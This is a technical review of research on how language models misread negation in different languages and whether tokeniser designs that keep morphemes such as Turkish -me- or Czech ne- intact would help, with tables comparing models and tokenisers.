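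Shaitarova and Rinaldi directly measured how many tokens the languages shared and found that this overlap didn't predict which language would transfer best to Russian. But their figures for Russian exactly repeat those for English and Spanish in the same table, which looks like a copying error. The finding therefore isn't strong evidence either way.

### How to isolate the tokeniser

None of these studies changes only the tokeniser. The Russian and legal tests also exclude negative affixes, so they can't show how well a model finds the scope of negation marked inside a word.

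Turkish would be a good language for the missing experiment. Researchers could train BERT-type models on the same text, each with a different tokeniser: one that always separates *-me-*, one that joins it to the stem, one that joins it to the tense ending and one that splits text into bytes. They would need to train each model several times to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

Native speakers would label each character in the test sentences as part of the negation marker, inside its scope or outside it. A small extra layer could predict each character's label from the vector of the token that contains it. Scoring characters would make results comparable across tokenisers, and a model could label the two parts of "gelme" differently.

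The test should include sentences with *değil*, the separate Turkish word for "not", as a control. If fused tokens cause scope errors, the models should differ on *-me-* but hardly at all on *değil*. Comparing common verbs with rare ones would show whether models memorise frequent fused forms. Running the test with and without telling the model where the marker is would separate failures to find the negation from failures to work out what it applies to.

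## Do models misread negation more often in some languages, and is the tokeniser to blame?

Models make more mistakes with negated sentences in some languages than in others. They often make more mistakes with affirmative sentences in those languages too, so a model may score low on negation only because it is weak in the language overall. To isolate the effect of negation, a study has to test the same statements with and without it in each language.

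### The same statements in four languages

*Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle negation in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian. Each item gives a model a premise to accept as true, then a hypothesis to judge as true or false. The hypotheses come in pairs that differ only in the negation of the main verb. If the premise is that *Quay* premiered at a theatre in New York City, "Quay premiered in LA" is false and "Quay didn't premiere in LA" is true. A model that handles negation perfectly should do equally well on both.

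The items come from two English collections. FEVER supplied 2,600 pairs about facts from Wikipedia, with premises of about 50 words. SNLI supplied 6,261 pairs about everyday scenes, with photo captions of about 14 words as premises. A rule-based program negated the English hypotheses, the researchers corrected its output by hand, and the translation service DeepL produced the other three language versions.

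The nine models were three sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. Averaging the published accuracies over all nine gives these percentages:

| Language | FEVER, affirmative | FEVER, negated | Loss | SNLI, affirmative | SNLI, negated | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.4 | 83.4 | 7 | 95.1 | 81.8 | 13 |
| German | 87.8 | 80.7 | 7 | 89.5 | 75.5 | 14 |
| Czech | 86.2 | 78.9 | 7 | 88.4 | 72.8 | 16 |
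| Ukrainian | 85.4 | 78.2 | 7 | 85.4 | 74.8 | 11 |

On FEVER, negation lowers scores by 7.0 to 7.3 points in every language. The models score 4.5 points lower in Czech than in English on negated statements, but they already score 4.2 points lower on affirmative ones, so nearly all of the gap comes from a general weakness in Czech. On SNLI, the drop varies more, from 11 points in Ukrainian to 16 in Czech.

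Vrabcová and colleagues contradict themselves about whether models handle negation worse in some languages than in others. They call robustness to negation language-dependent in their abstract, describe the variation between languages as not statistically significant at the start of their results, and then report a test that finds a significant difference (p = 0.0046). In follow-up tests on pairs of languages, negation harmed performance more in Czech than in any other language on SNLI, but on FEVER only the difference from English was significant. The lowest p-value in these follow-up tests was about 0.02, which would not be significant after a standard correction for 12 comparisons. The evidence that negation is especially hard for models in Czech is therefore weak, and it comes mostly from SNLI.

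Memorisation may also have distorted the English SNLI scores. Even the smallest Qwen model got 97% of the affirmative hypotheses right, and Vrabcová and colleagues wonder whether the Qwen models saw the original test during training. Memorised answers would help with the affirmative hypotheses but not the new negated ones, which would exaggerate the English loss. Without the Qwen models, the SNLI losses are 9.6 points in English, 10.4 in German, 12.9 in Czech and 7.8 in Ukrainian, so Czech still has the largest loss and Ukrainian the smallest.

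The type of text made more difference than the language. In English, the loss was almost twice as large on SNLI as on FEVER. FEVER premises usually state the fact that decides the answer, while SNLI captions require more common sense to interpret.

### Larger models with the same tokeniser

Larger models also tended to lose less accuracy to negation. When Vrabcová and colleagues ranked the models by size and by how little accuracy they lost, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.867, where 1 would mean that every larger model lost less than every smaller one. The correlation was strong on FEVER (0.87 to 0.90, depending on the language) and much weaker on SNLI (0.15 to 0.40).

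This differs from an earlier result. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) found that models such as GPT-3 were insensitive to the presence of negation, and that making models larger hardly helped. Vrabcová and colleagues suggest that the results differ because newer models are better trained and their own test is simpler.

The three Llama models share a tokeniser, so they all split a Czech verb into the same pieces. On the Czech FEVER items, negation lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 10.1 points, the 8-billion model's by 7.5 and the 70-billion model's by 1.0. The largest model can nearly always handle the prefix *ne-* when the premise is explicit, however the tokeniser splits it. On the Czech SNLI items, however, the 70-billion model still lost 9.4 points, compared with 12.6 for the smallest.

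Models also fail when the "not" is a plain English word. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that a model had answered correctly and added *not*, *n't*, *never* or *by no means*. Asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model should name some other city, such as Paris. Here is how often each model repeated its original answer instead:

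| Model | Repeated answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4 |

These rates probably overstate how often the models misread ordinary sentences. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the more likely question. The study also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026.

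Poor token splits can't explain most of these failures, because "not" and "never" are normally single tokens. Yoon and colleagues found signs that the negation affected the models even when they repeated the original answer. In Gemma 3 12B, one attention head draws on the words that identify that answer, such as "Spain". The negation reduced the head's attention to those words from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, and from 38% to 17% when it repeated it. The model was also more likely to repeat an answer if it had been more confident of it.

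Yoon and colleagues then trained the same model to respond more strongly to negation, without changing its tokeniser. After training, it changed its answer on 97% of questions of the kind used in training, up from 58%, and on 85% of questions from five other sets, up from 47%.

### Negation lost in translation

A translation system can produce a fluent sentence that means the opposite of the original. In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) trained systems to translate English to and from German and Chinese, then checked by hand how they translated each negation. The systems translated negation correctly 95.7% of the time from English to German, 94.8% from German to English, 93.4% from English to Chinese and 91.7% from Chinese to English. A rephrased negation counted as correct if it kept the meaning.

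In every translation direction except German to English, the most common error was dropping the negation. In one Chinese sentence, the system translated 不幸 ("unhappily") as "fortunately".

Some of the dropped negations were in Chinese idioms that a word-segmentation program had kept whole. Tang and colleagues split these idioms into characters and translated them again. The system now translated the 无, "without", in 无病呻吟, literally "to groan without illness", but it still dropped the second 不 in 不高不矮, "neither tall nor short". Splitting the idioms fixed only a few errors, though the system had not been trained on idioms split this way and might have done better if it had. This is direct evidence that segmentation can cause a model to drop a negation. The fault here was under-segmentation, in a language whose "not" is usually a separate word.

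Another possible explanation is the training data. Tang and colleagues estimated that 16.8% of the Chinese-English sentence pairs had a negation marker in the Chinese but none in the English, often because the translator had rephrased it. A system trained on such pairs may learn to leave the marker out. The estimate is rough, since the program that detected negation misjudged 30 of the 100 pairs checked by hand. For example, it counted the 非 in 南非, "South Africa", as a negation and overlooked English words like "unknown".

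They also traced how much information about each marker reached the part of the system that produces the translation. This amount barely correlated with whether the system dropped the negation. As in the example about the capital of Spain, the marker seems to reach the model's later stages even when it doesn't affect the answer.

Translation has improved since then. Nguyen and colleagues, who found negation directions that work across languages, also checked ordinary translations of their 216 longer sentences. All six of their open models preserved the polarity of the main clause at least 97% of the time when translating from English, and at least 93% when translating into English. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Tang and colleagues also required the negated word and the scope to be right, and their Chinese tests came from Sherlock Holmes stories.

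A program that only looks for words like "not" can overstate the remaining error rate. One such program rejected 49 English translations of short Chinese sentences, but 44 of them expressed the negation with other words, such as "unclear".

### Captions in seven languages

In April 2026, a study of models that match text to images reported much larger gaps. Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities in Negation Understanding Across Languages in Vision-Language Models*, gave three such models photographs with four possible captions each, so guessing would score 25%. These models tend to match "there is no boat" to a picture of a boat. The researchers also tried a proposed repair, SpaceVLM, which separates what a caption says is present from what it says is absent. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after the repair:

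| Language | CLIP | SigLIP | MultiCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3 → 62.5 | 34.6 → 54.6 | 40.6 → 66.1 |
| Spanish | 33.6 → 56.2 | 33.1 → 56.8 | 41.3 → 67.5 |
| Greek | 18.0 → 33.9 | 28.1 → 46.0 | 38.9 → 66.4 |
| Tagalog | 11.8 → 50.7 | 27.2 → 31.0 | 41.6 → 50.6 |
| Chinese | 25.5 → 30.7 | 31.9 → 12.4 | 42.5 → 38.6 |
| Arabic | 15.7 → 16.6 | 28.3 → 30.1 | 40.6 → 34.5 |
| Russian | 20.4 → 19.1 | 30.4 → 19.8 | 43.3 → 36.3 |

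Before the repair, only CLIP, which was trained mainly on English, scores much higher in English than in most of the other languages. MultiCLIP was trained on many languages, and its scores across them differ by at most 4.4 points, with English below Spanish, Tagalog, Chinese and Russian. These scores contradict Moraitaki and colleagues' conclusion that the models handle negation better in English than in other languages. The study reports no scores for captions without negation, so CLIP's low scores in Arabic or Greek may simply mean that it can't process those languages.

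The SpaceVLM repair creates a gap in MultiCLIP that wasn't there before. Moraitaki and colleagues link the repair's success to grammar, saying it helps languages that negate with independent particles more than those with complex morphology (Russian and Arabic) or several different particles (Chinese). The grouping is doubtful, since the ordinary Russian "not" is the separate word *не*. A simpler explanation, which they also mention, is that SpaceVLM divides captions in a way that suits English syntax and uses a threshold set on English data. They recommend tokenisers that preserve negation but didn't test any.

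### What else differs between languages

Training data is the best-supported rival explanation. Güven and colleagues measured it more directly in their test of words such as Turkish *hiçbir şey*, "anything", which need a negation nearby. In the Llama, Qwen and Aya models, accuracy rose with a language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. The relationship was not significant in Gemma and Apertus, whose developers emphasised covering many languages more.

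The languages with the lowest averages also don't fit the claim that the tokeniser is to blame. The 12 multilingual models averaged 77.7% on Icelandic and 83.1% on Norwegian Nynorsk, although both languages negate with a separate word. They averaged 94.6% on Turkish and 94.8% on Persian, which put the negation inside the verb, compared with 92.0% overall. The Icelandic and Nynorsk tests have only 47 and 30 items, but the larger Czech and Slovak tests also show a gap that the form of negation can't explain. Both languages use the prefix *ne-*, yet the models averaged 90.3% on Czech and 84.3% on Slovak. The tokeniser might still contribute to that gap, since a vocabulary learned from less Slovak text might split Slovak verbs less well.

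Machine translation explains part of the difference in the four-language study. Vrabcová and colleagues also tested the models on a Czech version of the FEVER items that a person had checked. The models averaged 88.8% on its affirmative statements, compared with 86.2% on DeepL's version, a gain that closes more than half of the gap with English. But the loss from negation was 9 points on the checked version and 7 on DeepL's, so poor translation can't be the cause of that loss. The researchers reviewed 600 rows of each translated set and found some strange errors but no systematic ones. DeepL translated "A man isn't eating pb and j" (peanut butter and jelly) into Ukrainian as a man not eating ice cream with soy beans, and it made this mistake only when the sentence was negated.

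Moraitaki and colleagues used Google Translate and had native speakers check 30 samples per language, about 0.5% of the set. Güven and colleagues avoided translation problems by starting from sentences originally written in each language.

Negative concord, in which several negative words express one negation, could lead a model to count two negations and cancel them. In Güven and colleagues' test, the multilingual models did about equally well in languages with concord (92.1% on average) and without it (91.8%). But the test can't rule out miscounting, because a model can predict a negated verb after Czech *nikdo*, "nobody", and still misread the sentence.

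Neither concord nor flexible word order is enough to explain the poor Czech results, though Vrabcová and colleagues suggest both as reasons. Ukrainian has both and had the smallest loss on SNLI. In every model that Güven and colleagues tested, accuracy fell as more words separated the negation from the word that needed it, though the effect was weaker in larger models. Word order may therefore cause errors by moving related words apart, which can happen in any language.

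### The case against the tokeniser

The comparison between Czech and Ukrainian is also the best test of the tokeniser in these studies. The languages are related and similar in grammar, but Ukrainian writes its "not" as a separate word. Vrabcová and colleagues' figures for the average length of the hypotheses show the difference:

| Language | Words added by negation, FEVER | Words added by negation, SNLI |
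|---|---|---|
| English | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Ukrainian | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| German | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Czech | 0.0 | 0.1 |

To negate a sentence, English adds "not" and often an auxiliary such as "did". Czech usually adds only the two-letter prefix *ne-* to the verb. A Czech sentence therefore gives a model much less visible evidence of the negation, and a tokeniser can merge the prefix with the verb.

If that were a serious obstacle, negation should lower scores more in Czech than in Ukrainian. On FEVER, the models lose 7.3 points in Czech and 7.2 in Ukrainian. On SNLI, they lose 15.6 and 10.6, but three of the five points of difference arise because the models already score lower in Ukrainian without negation. On the negated SNLI statements, they score only two points higher in Ukrainian than in Czech. The prefix could explain a gap of that size, but so could differences in training data or translation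 quality.

Results from Turkish and Persian provide some evidence against blaming the tokeniser. Güven and colleagues also tested a simple statistical model that counts sequences of up to five whole words. It scored 40.7% in Turkish and 34.1% in Persian, below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because it treats every form of a verb as an unrelated word. The multilingual language models scored above 94% on the same sentences, so the pieces their tokenisers produced usually carried enough information to detect the negation.

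None of these studies compared a model's results on negated verbs whose marker is a separate token with its results on those whose marker isn't, so they can't rule out some harm from tokenisation, especially in small models and rare verbs. Vrabcová and colleagues have published their sentences and code, which would make that comparison fairly easy for Czech. The Ukrainian versions of the same hypotheses would serve as a control, because a statement that is hard for reasons unrelated to the prefix should be hard in both languages.

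Even if models did better with a tokeniser that always separated *ne-*, the separation might not be the reason. Antall and Saha (2026), in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, note that tokenisers designed around morphemes usually also cut text into smaller pieces. In tests on Amharic and Hausa, they varied these properties one at a time. Grouping Amharic words by their real roots, instead of scrambled ones, improved the recognition of names by almost five points, while finer cuts helped or hurt depending on the language and on which of two versions of the software was used. A fair test of Czech negation would therefore need a control tokeniser that cuts verbs just as often as the one that separates *ne-*, but in the wrong places.

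## Which tokeniser designs keep morphemes intact, and at what cost?

A tokeniser that always separated Czech *ne-* would have to detect where the prefix ends, which letter frequencies often don't show. Most designs that try to keep morphemes intact therefore use outside knowledge, such as a list of correctly split words, a dictionary with grammar rules, or a neural network that predicts boundaries. One design changes only how it treats spaces. Published results mostly measure how well tokens align with morphemes, token counts and performance on general tasks rather than negation, so worked examples are the best guide to how each design would treat a negative affix.

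### Keeping merges inside morphemes

Asgari, El Kheir and Sadraei Javaheri (2025), in *MorphBPE*, split the training words into morphemes before running BPE. The algorithm then merges the most frequent pair as usual, but skips any pair that spans a morpheme boundary.

The three-word Turkish corpus that produced the token "gelme" splits into morphemes as *gel-di* "came" (10 times), *gel-me-di* "did not come" (6) and *gel-mek* "to come" (8). After four merges, both plain BPE and MorphBPE have the tokens "gel", "di" and "me". Plain BPE then joins "gel" and "me", which occur together 14 times. MorphBPE can't merge across a morpheme boundary, so it joins "me" and "k" inside the infinitive ending, and then has nothing left to merge. It splits *gelmedi* into "gel", "me" and "di", with the negation as a separate token.

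MorphBPE uses morpheme boundaries only during training. It splits new text by replaying its merges, as ordinary BPE does, so it works with existing software. However, Bauwens and Delobelle (2024) point out in *BPE-knockout* that a BPE tokeniser trained on pre-split words can still merge across boundaries when it splits new text. For example, Turkish *elime*, "to my hand", consists of *el* "hand", *-im* "my" and *-e* "to". The learned merge of *m* and *e* joins letters from the last two morphemes, so the word ends in "me", which looks like the negation suffix.

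Bauwens and Delobelle correct a finished BPE tokeniser instead. They run it on words whose morphemes they know and count two things for each merge *m*: how often the tokeniser applies it, N(m), and how often it removes a boundary that should stay, B(m). They disable the merge if it does harm at least half the time:

B(m) / N(m) ≥ 1/2

In English, for example, RoBERTa's tokeniser is quick to merge *e* and *s*, which makes it impossible to split "horseshoe" into "horse" and "shoe".

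In the Turkish example, the merge of "gel" and "me" removes a boundary in both *gelmedi* and *gelmek*, so its ratio is 2/2 and it has to go. If the reference list also contains *elime*, the merge of *m* and *e* has a ratio of only 1/3 and stays. The table shows the results of five merges, with "ge" as the first:

| Word | Morphemes | BPE | MorphBPE | BPE after knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gelmedi | gel-me-di | gelme, di | gel, me, di | gel, me, di |
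| gelmek | gel-mek | gelme, k | gel, mek | gel, me, k |
| elime | el-im-e | e, l, i, me | e, l, i, me | e, l, i, me |

Neither method repairs *elime*, because a merge either applies to all words or to none.

Disabling a merge is more complicated when longer tokens depend on it. If plain BPE had continued to eight merges, making each training word a single token, it would have built *gelmek* from "gelme" and "k". Knockout deletes "gelme" but lets the tokeniser join "gel", "me" and "k" in one step, so *gelmek* remains a single token even though it contains a morpheme boundary.

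Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2026), in *ReBPE*, address this by repeating the knockout and adding new merges between rounds. In this example, ReBPE would first join "me" and "k" into "mek". The next round could then separate "gel" from "mek" without breaking the infinitive ending. They tested the method on 14 European languages, starting from BPE vocabularies of 32,768 tokens. These are some of the alignment scores (F1):

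| Language | BPE | BPE-knockout | ReBPE | ReBPE vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 45,925 |
| English | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 44,508 |
| French | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 43,252 |
| Hungarian | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 45,761 |
| Russian | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 48,099 |

The improvements are large, but Bauwens and de Lhoneux deliberately scored each tokeniser on the words they had used to correct it. The scores therefore measure how well it learned the reference splits, and it may do worse on new words. The ReBPE vocabularies are also, on average, about a third larger than the BPE vocabularies they started from. Even then, only 37% of the cuts in Czech words fall on a morpheme boundary. Bauwens and de Lhoneux didn't train any language models with these tokenisers.

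### The same token with or without a space

The method in *Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces* (Gow-Smith, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, 2022) uses no information about morphemes. Most tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so the same letters have one token at the start of a word and another inside it. BERT's tokeniser, for example, splits "beatable" into "beat" and "able", and "unbeatable" into "un", "beat" and "able". These splits are correct, but the two "beat" tokens have different IDs, so the model starts with no sign that they are related.

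Gow-Smith and colleagues made every space a separate token, both when training the tokeniser and when using it. They trained BPE and unigram tokenisers with 16,000 tokens on English Wikipedia, with these results (␣ marks an attached space):

| Word | Unigram, usual | Unigram, separate spaces | BPE, usual | BPE, separate spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| saturated | ␣sat, ur, ated | saturated | ␣sat, urated | sat, urated |
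| unsaturated | ␣un, sa, tur, ated | un, saturated | ␣uns, atur, ated | un, sat, urated |
| unequal | ␣un, e, qual | un, equal | ␣un, equ, al | une, qual |
| unicycle | ␣un, i, cycle | uni, cycle | ␣un, icy, cle | un, icy, cle |

When spaces are treated as separate tokens, the unigram tokeniser splits "unsaturated" into "un" and the same token it uses for "saturated". It also no longer wrongly splits "un" from "unicycle". BPE splits "unsaturated" better than before but "unequal" worse, because it joins the prefix to the first letter of the stem.

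For words with only prefixes, the change raised alignment F1 from 0.40 to 0.55 for BPE and from 0.64 to 0.67 for unigram. For words with only suffixes, BPE's score hardly changed and unigram's fell from 0.61 to 0.54. The method therefore looks better suited to Czech than to Turkish. *Nevím*, "I don't know", could share its second token with *vím*, "I know", whereas the Turkish negative suffix never comes directly after a space. Gow-Smith and colleagues tested only English, but the method needs no tool or word list for a new language.

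The main drawback of making every space a separate token is that text takes more tokens, about 60% more for English Wikipedia. Gow-Smith and colleagues trained RoBERTa-type models for an equal number of steps and tested them on GLUE, a collection of general English tasks. With the unigram tokeniser, the average score fell from 81.5 to 78.4 when every space was a token.

They then removed the space tokens after splitting the text. The GLUE score recovered to 81.9, and the model also did best at classifying rare derived words by topic, scoring 68.8 on words from Reddit against 67.8 for the usual unigram tokeniser. They pretrained each model only once, so a one-point difference could partly be chance.

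Removing spaces also loses information. "Not able" and "notable" could both become the tokens "not" and "able", and only context would show whether there was a negation. A model that writes text also needs spaces to mark where each word ends.

### Dictionaries with a fallback

Raja (2026), in *வேர்ச்சொல் (VerChol)*, built a vocabulary for Tamil from a dictionary and grammar rules instead of learned merges. VerChol tries four ways of cutting a word, in this order:

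1. Keep the word whole if it is in the vocabulary.
2. Split it into a root and suffixes, using lists of 11,974 roots and 266 suffixes.
3. Split it into syllables.
4. Split it into characters.

For example, the Tamil word *vīṭukaḷukku*, "for the houses", consists of *vīṭu* "house", a plural suffix and a case suffix. Raja describes how BPE can cut the word before the last vowel of the root. If the whole word isn't in VerChol's vocabulary, the second step separates the root from the two suffixes.

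Raja compared token counts on 483,313 different words from Tamil Wikipedia. VerChol averaged 1.86 tokens per word, compared with 2.85 for a BPE tokeniser trained on the same text and 3.52 for the tokeniser of Sarvam-1, a model for Indian languages. Keeping morphemes intact therefore doesn't always take more tokens. VerChol's vocabulary is about twice the size of the BPE one, but a smaller version with 12,991 vocabulary entries did nearly as well, at 1.89. The comparison also favours VerChol because it counts each word once, which gives rare words, where the rules help most, far more weight than they would have in ordinary text.

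VerChol kept 36% of these words whole, so it could encode a common negated verb as a single token without separating the negation marker. Raja's comparison also doesn't show whether a language model learns more from these tokens.

A new language needs its own lists of roots and suffixes, plus rules for its sounds and syllables. Raja estimates that this would take about a week for Kannada or Telugu, which are related to Tamil. Swahili would need an extension to handle prefixes, which it uses to negate verbs.

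*Tokens with Meaning* (Bayram, Fincan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Turkish tokeniser that combines 20,000 roots and 72 affixes with 12,696 ordinary subword tokens for everything else. The 72 affix tokens represent 177 written forms. For example, the plural is written *-ler* or *-lar* depending on the vowels of the stem, but both forms share one token. *Gelmedi* "did not come" and *okumadı* "did not read" would presumably share a negation token too, although one has *-me-* and the other *-ma-*. This would give the model a more consistent signal of negation than any tokeniser that preserves the spelling.

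The disadvantage appears when the tokeniser turns tokens back into text and has to choose a spelling for each affix. *Morpheus* (Şakar, 2026) reports that the tokeniser converts *saatlerde*, "at the hours", into *saatlarda*, which isn't a word. Turkish suffixes normally match the last vowel of the stem, but *saat* is an exception. The tokeniser restored 95.4% of 30,204 separate words correctly but none of 5,000 lines of ordinary text, partly because it also puts spaces between the pieces of a word. This matters less for a model that only classifies text, but a chatbot using the tokeniser would produce misspelled Turkish.

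A dictionary alone also can't resolve ambiguous words such as *gelme* ("don't come" or "coming"). That takes context. Gueta and colleagues tested two Hebrew methods, and the better one also used context.

### A network that predicts the boundaries

Şakar's own tokeniser, Morpheus, is a small neural network for Turkish. It estimates the probability of a morpheme boundary between each pair of adjacent letters. It learns partly from Morfessor's splits, which Şakar corrected with a list of roots, and partly from tasks that reward useful vectors for whole words.

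A definite cut would prevent the second kind of training from adjusting the boundaries, because a small change in a probability usually wouldn't move any cut. During training, Morpheus therefore calculates how likely each letter is to belong to each piece of the word. If pieces are numbered from 0, the calculation is:

P(j, k) = b(j) × P(j−1, k−1) + (1 − b(j)) × P(j−1, k)

P(j, k) is the probability that letter *j* is in piece *k*, and b(j) is the probability of a boundary just before that letter. The first term covers the case where a new piece starts at letter *j*, and the second covers the case where it doesn't.

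Suppose the network gives *gelmedi* a boundary probability of 0.9 after *gel*, 0.8 after *me* and 0 everywhere else (invented figures). The final *di* then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of being in the third piece, 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 of being in the second, and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of being in the first. After training, the network makes definite cuts.

Morpheus never changes any letters, and it falls back to bytes for characters outside its vocabulary, so it can restore any text exactly. It correctly splits *köpeğim*, "my dog", into "köpeğ" and "im", but wrongly splits *saatlerde* into "saatler" and "de", leaving the plural suffix attached to the stem. The same kind of error could leave a negative suffix attached to its stem.

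Şakar compared it with other tokenisers and trained a language model of about 58 million parameters with each:

| Tokeniser | Alignment (F1) | Tokens per word | Lines restored exactly (%) | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morpheus | 0.61 | 1.90 | 100 | 1.451 |
| Byte-level BPE | 0.44 | 1.56 | 100 | 1.411 |
| Unigram | 0.36 | 1.54 | 98.7 | 1.416 |
| BPE | 0.35 | 1.48 | 98.7 | 1.425 |
| WordPiece | 0.35 | 1.48 | 24.2 | 1.380 |
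| Bayram and colleagues | 0.65 | 1.98 | 0 | 1.407 |

Bits per character measures how hard the text is for the model to predict, so lower is better. The last two tokenisers have an unfair advantage because they discard details of the text that the other models have to predict. Morpheus has much better alignment than byte-level BPE, the only other tokeniser that restored every line, but is 2.8% worse at prediction. Şakar trained each model once, for the same number of tokens, so the Morpheus model was trained on 624 million characters and the BPE model on 815 million. This may account for some of the difference.

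The alignment scores come from MorphScore, which normally doesn't separate the Turkish negative suffix from what follows it, so they don't show how often Morpheus makes the negation a separate token.

On the test text, Morpheus produced 30% more tokens than byte-level BPE. It also took 1.8 times as long to generate the same amount of text, at 474 characters per second compared with 874. Şakar attributes the slowdown to the longer sequences, but 30% more tokens should only make generation take about 1.3 times as long, so something else must contribute.

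The first version of Şakar's paper reported that a model using Morpheus predicted text better than models using the other tokenisers that restore text exactly. The corrected version reversed the ranking. In the first version, Morpheus had mistakenly dropped the punctuation, so its model had less to predict.

Morpheus's whole-word vectors are probably unsuitable for detecting negation. Training moves the vectors for all forms of a root closer together, and a simple classifier could barely recover a noun's number or case from its vector. *Geldi* ("came") and *gelmedi* ("did not come") share a root, so their vectors may also be hard to tell apart.

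### Roots that don't stay together

All these designs divide a word into consecutive pieces, which doesn't work when other letters separate those of the root. Bauwens and de Lhoneux give the example of Arabic *kitaab* "book" and *kutub* "books", which share the root *k-t-b*. A single token for *kutub* would keep the three root letters together, but their method would split that token because it crosses morpheme boundaries.

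*Splintering Nonconcatenative Languages for Better Tokenization* (Gazit, Shmidman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that rearranges letters before an ordinary tokeniser cuts the text. For example, the spelling of Hebrew *hixtiv*, "he dictated", corresponds to *h-k-t-y-b*, with a *y* interrupting the root *k-t-b*. A program could move the *h* and the *y* away from the root and record where they belong. BPE could then learn one token for the root and use it in *katav*, "he wrote", too. Deciding which letters to move is difficult because *h* and *y* also occur in roots.

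Rearranging letters should make little difference to ordinary negation in Hebrew, which uses the separate word *lo*. Standard Arabic also negates verbs with separate words. Egyptian Arabic often adds a prefix and a suffix, as in *ma-katab-sh*, "he didn't write", but an ordinary tokeniser can separate these because they are at the edges of the word.

*Morphemes without Borders* found only one morphology-aware design for Arabic in a large model, the MorphBPE tokeniser of the Arabic model Fanar. The study compared Fanar with six other models. It measured how well each model's cuts matched the morphemes of a standard Arabic corpus, then gave each model a root and a pattern and asked for the resulting word. For example, *k-t-b* with the passive participle pattern gives *maktūb*, "written". Some of the roots were invented, so the models couldn't have memorised those answers.

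| Model | Tokens per word | Boundary precision | Boundary recall | Correct, real roots (%) | Correct, invented roots (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 94.6 | 92.0 |
| ALLaM (Arabic) | 1.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 66.9 | 20.0 |
| Fanar (Arabic) | 1.91 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 56.9 | 52.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 2.11 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 43.1 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3 | 2.15 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 26.2 | 10.0 |

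Fanar's tokeniser was designed around morphemes, but it finds fewer morpheme boundaries than Qwen 3's, and a smaller share of its cuts are right. One possible reason is that its algorithm, MorphBPE, doesn't use morpheme boundaries when it splits new text. Farasa, a program for splitting Arabic words, scores above 0.9 on both measures, so it is possible to find the boundaries accurately.

Fanar loses less accuracy than ALLaM on invented roots, possibly because of its tokeniser. But it scored only 14% on them without an example in the prompt, so much depends on how well it follows the instructions. GPT-4 splits Arabic words into four pieces on average and still does far better than either Arabic model. It is also probably much larger, so the comparison can't show what a better tokeniser would add to a model of GPT-4's size.

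### Do models learn more from intact morphemes?

Asgari and colleagues trained models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters separately for English, Russian, Hungarian and Arabic. Training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was lower with MorphBPE than with plain BPE in every case.

Loss per token can be misleading, because shorter tokens are easier to predict. In Şakar's test, the Morpheus model's loss per token was about a fifth lower than the byte-level BPE model's, but the Morpheus model predicted the whole text slightly worse. MorphBPE also produces slightly more tokens per word than plain BPE, so shorter tokens could explain part of its advantage.

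A later version of the paper by Asgari, El Kheir and colleagues (2026) answers some of this criticism. It reports that MorphBPE's tokens aren't short enough to explain the lower loss, and that MorphBPE brings significant gains in Russian and Arabic on Belebele, a reading comprehension test. These results are among the best evidence for any of these designs, because the models were trained with identical vocabulary sizes and settings. They are weak evidence about negative affixes, however, since all four languages normally express "not" with a separate word.

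Other results are mixed. In *A Morpheme-Aware Child-Inspired Language Model*, Bölücü and Can trained small models on 10 million and 100 million words. Models with morpheme-based tokens scored about 20% higher than those with BPE on basic world knowledge, and about 40% higher on keeping track of things mentioned in a text. Shared morphemes should be most useful with so little training text, because a model sees many words only a few times.

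*MoVoC* combines morphemes with BPE tokens for languages written in the Ge'ez script, such as Amharic. Its token boundaries matched morpheme boundaries better, but translation quality didn't improve significantly. An overall translation score could hide an effect on negation, which Amharic marks on the verb, so negation would be worth testing separately.

### Why large models still use BPE

*Pruned BPE* (2026) lists Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Mistral among the models that use BPE tokenisers. The models' developers don't seem to have published their reasons for not using morphology, but the designs suggest several.

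Bauwens and Delobelle point out that BPE needs no hand-made language resources. Asgari and colleagues took their training text from FineWeb2, which covers more than 1,000 languages, but MorphyNet, the source of ReBPE's reference splits, covers only 15. A developer who split text into morphemes where reference splits existed would still need an ordinary tokeniser for the other languages and for computer code.

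A vocabulary shared between languages also creates conflicts. Joining "ne" and "t" is useful for the English word "net", but it crosses a morpheme boundary in Czech *netuším*, "I have no idea", which consists of *ne-* and *tuším*. BPE-knockout would keep or remove the merge for both languages at once, depending on which had more affected words in the reference list. Asgari and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate tokeniser for each language, as did Bauwens and de Lhoneux. A design with a separate dictionary or network per language would first have to identify the language of each word, which is difficult in short or mixed-language texts.

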